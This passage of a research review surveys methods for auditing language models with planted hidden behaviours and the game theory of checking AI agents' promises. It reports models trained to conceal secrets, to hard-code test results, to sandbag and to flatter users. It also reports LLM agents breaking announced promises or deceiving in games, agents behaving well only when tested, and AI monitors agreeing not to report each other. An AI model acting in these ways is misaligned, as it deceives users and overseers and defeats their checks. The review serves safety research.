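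Success is easier to measure when the hidden item is a single fact. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret. Their Taboo models give hints about a word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without saying it. Their User Gender models answer as if the user were a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. The third kind of model follows an instruction encoded in Base64 but refuses to reveal it.

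A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret. Its input specified the kind of secret to look for and included an exchange with the secret-keeper and the output of one elicitation method.

*Black-box* methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model generates the rest. In *user persona sampling*, the model generates the user's next message. The theory is that training suppresses the secret mainly in the assistant's replies.

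*White-box* methods use the model's internal states. Cywiński and colleagues applied the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into likely next tokens, and sparse autoencoders. To pick out the most informative features, they gave each one the score

(average activation on the chosen tokens) × ln(1/d),

where d is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the feature is active. A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on half of all tokens scores 2 × ln 2 ≈ 1.4. One with an average of only 1 that is active on one token in a thousand scores ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, because its activity is more unusual.

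The best method depended on the conversation. In ordinary exchanges, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders made the guesser considerably more accurate in most settings. The useful signal came from the secret, since the same readouts from models without the secret-keeping training gave almost no benefit.

When the exchange included a direct request for the secret, prefilling and user persona sampling did best, succeeding more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the coded instruction. White-box methods also improved on guessing from the exchange alone, but by less than those two methods. Training had strongly suppressed the Taboo word in English, and almost no method recovered it, although prefilling succeeded more often when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

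Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker white-box results by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret. Inspecting a model's activations while it refuses to answer a question about its hidden goal may therefore be a poor way to find that goal.

### A broader test of auditing tools

AuditBench applies the same idea to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right:

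| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and prefilling, with varied prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and user persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion outside the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |

Without the helper model, the same three black-box methods were no better than ordinary chat, because the investigator often failed to use them or used them badly.

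White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. For models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

The investigator sometimes had good evidence and still missed the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Features from a sparse autoencoder pointed to the formats used in competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made matters worse, because they often confessed to faults they did not have.

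Many of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, are closer to habits than to objectives, so it is a better test of whether a method can find hidden behaviour than of whether it can find the cause.

### Training models to report what they have learned

Introspection experiments mostly ask a model about its current state. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train models to report behaviours they have learned. They make hundreds of variants of one language model, each with a known planted behaviour. For example, one variant plays down fire risks, and another always recommends the cheapest home.

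They then train a single *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any variant. It should make the model that plays down fire risks describe this behaviour, and make the other model report its preference for cheap homes. Because the adapter is the same each time, it can't succeed by learning one answer and has to draw on the model it is attached to. A final round of training rewards accurate reports over invented ones.

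The adapters also work on behaviours they were not trained on. Shenoy and colleagues tested adapters that had not had the final round of training on unseen behaviours of familiar kinds. Accuracy rose from 37.7% on the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% on the one with 14 billion. On AuditBench, whose models differ much more from the training examples, an investigator with an adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the adapter's lead may be very small. At least one of the adapter's reports was correct for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models.

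Shenoy and colleagues also tried an adapter on a copy of the reward-model organism built from Llama 3.3 70B. Across 100 questions, the model admitted to 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a bias the model had never trained on, as one would expect if it had learned something more general than a set of habits. But it never said that it was trying to please reward models. The activation descriptions, by contrast, helped to identify the cause but not to find more quirks.

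Its main weakness is false reports. On a model without any of the behaviours from its training, an adapter tends to make the model claim one of them anyway. With an adapter attached, two models that secretly sandbagged reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, but so did similar models that did not sandbag in 15.8%. Suppose one model in 20 sandbags. After a single response that reports sandbagging, the chance that the model really does so is

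(0.05 × 0.330) / (0.05 × 0.330 + 0.95 × 0.158) ≈ 10%.

The difference in rates over many responses is more informative, but only if the auditor knows how often comparable innocent models make the same claim.

An auditor can also compare a model's neurons before and after further training. Each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, so neurons whose function has changed can indicate what the model learned. Shone and Dunlap (2026) use this method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* and report that it helps an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Unlike sparse autoencoders and adapters, the method needs no extra network and no labelled examples.

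### From planted aims to natural ones

Developers most want to find aims that a model has acquired during ordinary training, without anyone planting them. Success in an auditing game is only indirect evidence that they could find such aims.

Planted aims may be unusually easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a natural aim might emerge more diffusely. In an early draft of Cywiński and colleagues' study, white-box methods were unrealistically good at finding the Taboo word because training on few examples had biased the models' activations towards it. The team corrected this by adding ten times as many examples of unrelated chat. The reward-model organism was also easier to audit because the invented study gave its aim a name and a description that a verbalizer could repeat.

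Some tools also rely on a copy of the model from before it had the hidden trait. The neuron comparison requires one, and an adapter normally learns from variants of one. Shenoy and colleagues instead trained adapters on models that already had one of two hidden behaviours. The adapters still revealed the behaviours in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added later. An aim that emerged during a model's original training would therefore probably be harder to find with an adapter than one added afterwards.

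Players of an auditing game know that there is something to find. In AuditBench, the investigator gets ten guesses, with no penalty for nine wrong ones, and is never right to answer that nothing is hidden. Rosu and Wang (2026) studied such incentives in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. When they rewarded automated auditors simply for alarming results or for finding a planted behaviour, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. To keep false alarms rare, they had to change the reward and include models with nothing planted in them during training.

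A failed search is also limited evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose 20% of models have one, and an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden aim falls from 20% only to

(0.20 × 0.42) / (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) ≈ 9.5%.

If the audit finds only 22% of such aims, close to the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls to about 16%. Nobody knows the detection rate for natural aims.

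Model organisms are useful because they have a known right answer, which makes it possible to measure a detection rate. Researchers can count misses, compare tools on the same target and repeat a test after changing one thing. Such tests have shown that white-box tools help with some kinds of training and hinder with others. Failures are probably more informative than successes, because a tool that can't find a clearly defined, planted aim is unlikely to do better with a diffuse one.

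Planted aims aren't always easier to find than natural ones, however. AuditBench's models were trained specifically not to confess, and a model with a natural aim might not have had such training. Since nobody knows which model organisms most resemble future models, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds. It would also help to include more models with no planted aim and to leave auditors unsure whether there is anything to find.

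Work on natural cases has started from misbehaviour that people have already noticed. Lindsey says that finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour is one of the Anthropic interpretability team's current priorities. Researchers don't know the true cause in advance, so they need independent evidence to confirm a proposed one. When Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly replied in Russian, they could confirm the cause by finding the faulty training examples, but an aim is much harder to confirm than a mistake in the data.

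## Commitment as a promise others can check

A standing objective can shape an agent's behaviour whether or not anyone knows about it. But a binding promise is meant to change what someone else does, so it works only if that person has reason to believe it.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), illustrates commitment with the legal "right" of companies to be sued. This right is useful to a company because a bank will lend more readily to a borrower it can take to court. He argues that people need promises whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. But they can't always check whether a promise has been kept. For example, someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot can't see how the voter voted, so he may have to pay according to who wins.

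Inspecting an AI agent's weights or activations might offer a more direct check, if they show what the agent will do.

### Programs that read each other's code

The standard example of an agreement with an incentive to cheat is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
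|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent gets more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true of the partner, so both defect and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by cooperating. If they play only once, promising to cooperate doesn't help, because there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

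Now suppose that each player submits a computer program to play for her, and that each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Submitting this program commits a player to cooperating with a copy of it, and the other program can check that commitment by reading the code. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program then defects. Neither can gain by switching alone, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*.

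Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Cooperation between copies is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoid this problem with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots may seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. However, a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate. It says that if a formal system containing ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. The argument is:

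1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
4. The formal system can prove step 3, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B". Both FairBots therefore find the proofs they need and cooperate.

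The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it works even if they are written in different programming languages. A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it if the formal system proves only true statements.

A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study such programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. These programs treat two opponents the same if the opponents act the same. The obvious version never finishes when it plays against a copy of itself, because each copy simulates the other simulating it, and so on.

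### When others can read an agent imperfectly

People can often tell whom to trust, even though they have no source code to exchange. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, describes people as *translucent*, meaning that others can read their dispositions imperfectly. He argues that it can be rational to be disposed to keep agreements with people who have the same disposition, because those people will be less willing to cooperate with someone they expect to cheat.

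A simple calculation shows how accurate the readings must be. Suppose the partner inspects the agent and cooperates only if the reading says that the agent will keep its promise. An agent that will keep it gets a good reading with probability p, and one that will break it gets a good reading by mistake with probability q. On the payoffs above, the agent can expect

keeping the promise: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

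breaking the promise: 5 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q.

An agent therefore does better by keeping the promise if 3p is greater than 1 + 4q. With p = 0.95, this means 2.85 > 1 + 4q, so q must be below about 0.46. Keeping the promise would still be the better choice even if the partner mistook 45% of cheats for honest agents.

This example is only an illustration, and its result depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for cheating a trusting partner were 50 instead of 5, q would have to be below about 0.04. Even with the original payoffs, p must exceed q by more than a third, which requires a balanced accuracy above 0.67. Neither probe that Cooney and colleagues tested on trained-in lies reached that level.

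The calculation also takes the partner's behaviour for granted. Suppose he can decline to deal and get 1. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.4, if only one agent in ten keeps its promises, then an agent with a good reading is honest with probability

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.21.

Cooperating would then earn the partner about 0.63 on average, so he should decline even after a favorable reading. He might also be tempted to cheat an agent he knows to be honest, so the agent needs some way to read him too.

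### How much must a reading reveal?

In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues extended program equilibrium to cases in which each program gets only partial information about the other (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*). They proved that transparency achieves nothing if both players have what the paper calls *undetectable deviations*. A player has these if she can always replace her program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes whatever action she wants.

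Suppose two programs cooperate, and one player swaps hers for a defector that looks identical. The other program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates. She gets 5 instead of 3, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. In the calculation above, q equals p for the lookalike, and 3p can never exceed 1 + 4p.

Behavioural tests can't detect an agent that cooperates on every test input and defects elsewhere, so they can deter cheating only if the agent can't tell tests from real use. Duclaux and colleagues note that evaluation awareness in AI systems raises this concern. Reading internal states could help if it reveals differences that tests miss, but not if a developer can change the agent's behaviour without changing the reading.

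They also simulated populations drawn from eight simple programs, in which the programs that earned more became more common. Each program cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. When the programs required a probability of 0.8, every population ended in mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, and in full cooperation if it removed 48%. When the programs required certainty, only full transparency was enough. The sharpness of these thresholds depends partly on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, and the thresholds might be less sharp with a larger or different set of programs.

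But more cooperation isn't always good. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work. If such agents can verify each other's promises, they may be able to agree not to report each other.

### How a trained network differs from a readable program

These results are hard to apply to a trained network because nobody can yet reliably prove from a large language model's weights what it will do. Anyone with the weights can calculate the output for one input, but a promise such as "I will not resell your data" covers a vast number of inputs. FairBot would find no proof that such a network would cooperate, so it would defect. Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability to help identify aspects of a model's computation that other agents can reason about, but this would probably provide evidence about the model's behaviour rather than proof.

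Simulation seems better suited to networks, since a partner can run a copy of the agent on the situation he cares about. But he would need to know what else will be in the agent's context, including private instructions and messages from other people. The agent might also recognise that it is being simulated and behave well only then.

Another difficulty is that a promise concerns what an agent will do later, but an activation describes the agent at only one moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* raises the similar problem of why we should expect transparent people, whose intentions others can see, to carry out an intention once they would gain by ignoring it. One answer is to design agents that follow a fixed rule instead of whatever they intend at the time. A short program can be such a rule, and its opponent can read all of it. But a language model's settled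 choice may change when a new message arrives, and evidence that it has a standing objective doesn't show that the objective will survive further training.

Dividing an exchange into small steps may help when promises are hard to enforce, as Schelling advises. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to charity on condition that the other does too, each may be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep his own money. If they divide the sum into many small payments, neither risks more than one payment at a time. Two AI agents could divide a large exchange in the same way and take a new reading of each other's internal states before each step. Each reading would then have to remain valid only until the next step, though an agent could still cheat within a step.

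Finally, the model that the partner inspects must be the one that acts. In Tennenholtz's setting, this is guaranteed because the computer that compares the two programs also runs them. But a company could show its partner one set of weights and deploy another, or deploy the same weights with a different prompt, tools or memory, any of which might change what the agent does. Comparing the two files would show whether the weights match, but the partner would also need evidence of which weights and instructions the company's servers are using. That evidence has to come from outside the model, for example from an auditor or secure hardware.

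### Experiments with language models

One way around unreadable weights is to have a language model write a program that acts for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can understand such programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' class names were hidden and 84.2% of the time when nearly all meaningful names in the code were hidden. These scores are respectable, but a partner needs to know how the program will treat him, which is harder to predict.

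They then had copies of Kimi-K2, an open model, write programs to play each other. Each match lasted ten rounds, with the payoffs above. After each match, the models saw the opponent's code and could rewrite their own. Some were told to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their score. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code designed mainly to mislead its reader, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

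This is weak evidence that readable code made promises credible, because players who meet repeatedly can punish defection without reading any code. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and later relied more on the history of play. Comparing single-round matches with and without visible code would isolate the effect of being able to read it.

Language models' promises are often unreliable when nothing backs them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine frontier models in six one-round games and found that the models departed from a publicly announced action in about 56.6% of scenarios. Some of these departures benefited the other players, so not all of them were cheating. But most of the models broke promises without saying so, which would make it hard to catch them by reading their text.

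*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, November 2026) reports the closest experiment so far to checking a promise from activations. Copies of Gemma-3-12B exchanged messages and played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. A program reversed each chosen action with a probability of 10%, so a player who saw a defection couldn't be sure it was deliberate.

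Messages helped honest players recover from such accidents. After both defected, agents with neutral instructions returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. These agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, whereas agents instructed to deceive broke 84%. In a separate four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round with messages and 3.76 without. The others couldn't exclude it from the resource, so its false promises went unpunished.

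Tirapongprasert and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the deceptive agents' activations in 1,261 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma where the agents had promised to cooperate. The probe separated rounds where the agent intended to cooperate from those where it intended to defect with an AUROC of 1.00. A classifier using facts from the prompt, such as the history of play, scored 0.76, and one using the text of the message scored 0.65.

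The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The probe read the activation at the token where the model declared its action, which makes the imminent-mention objection hard to answer. The agent also intended to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 rounds, and the researchers did not test whether altering the activations changed the action.

A partner deciding whether to rely on an agent's promise needs a reading of the agent's internal state when it makes the promise, before either side has acted. A more useful experiment would record the agent's activations at that point and use them to predict whether it keeps the promise several rounds later, including after an unexpected chance to profit by breaking it.
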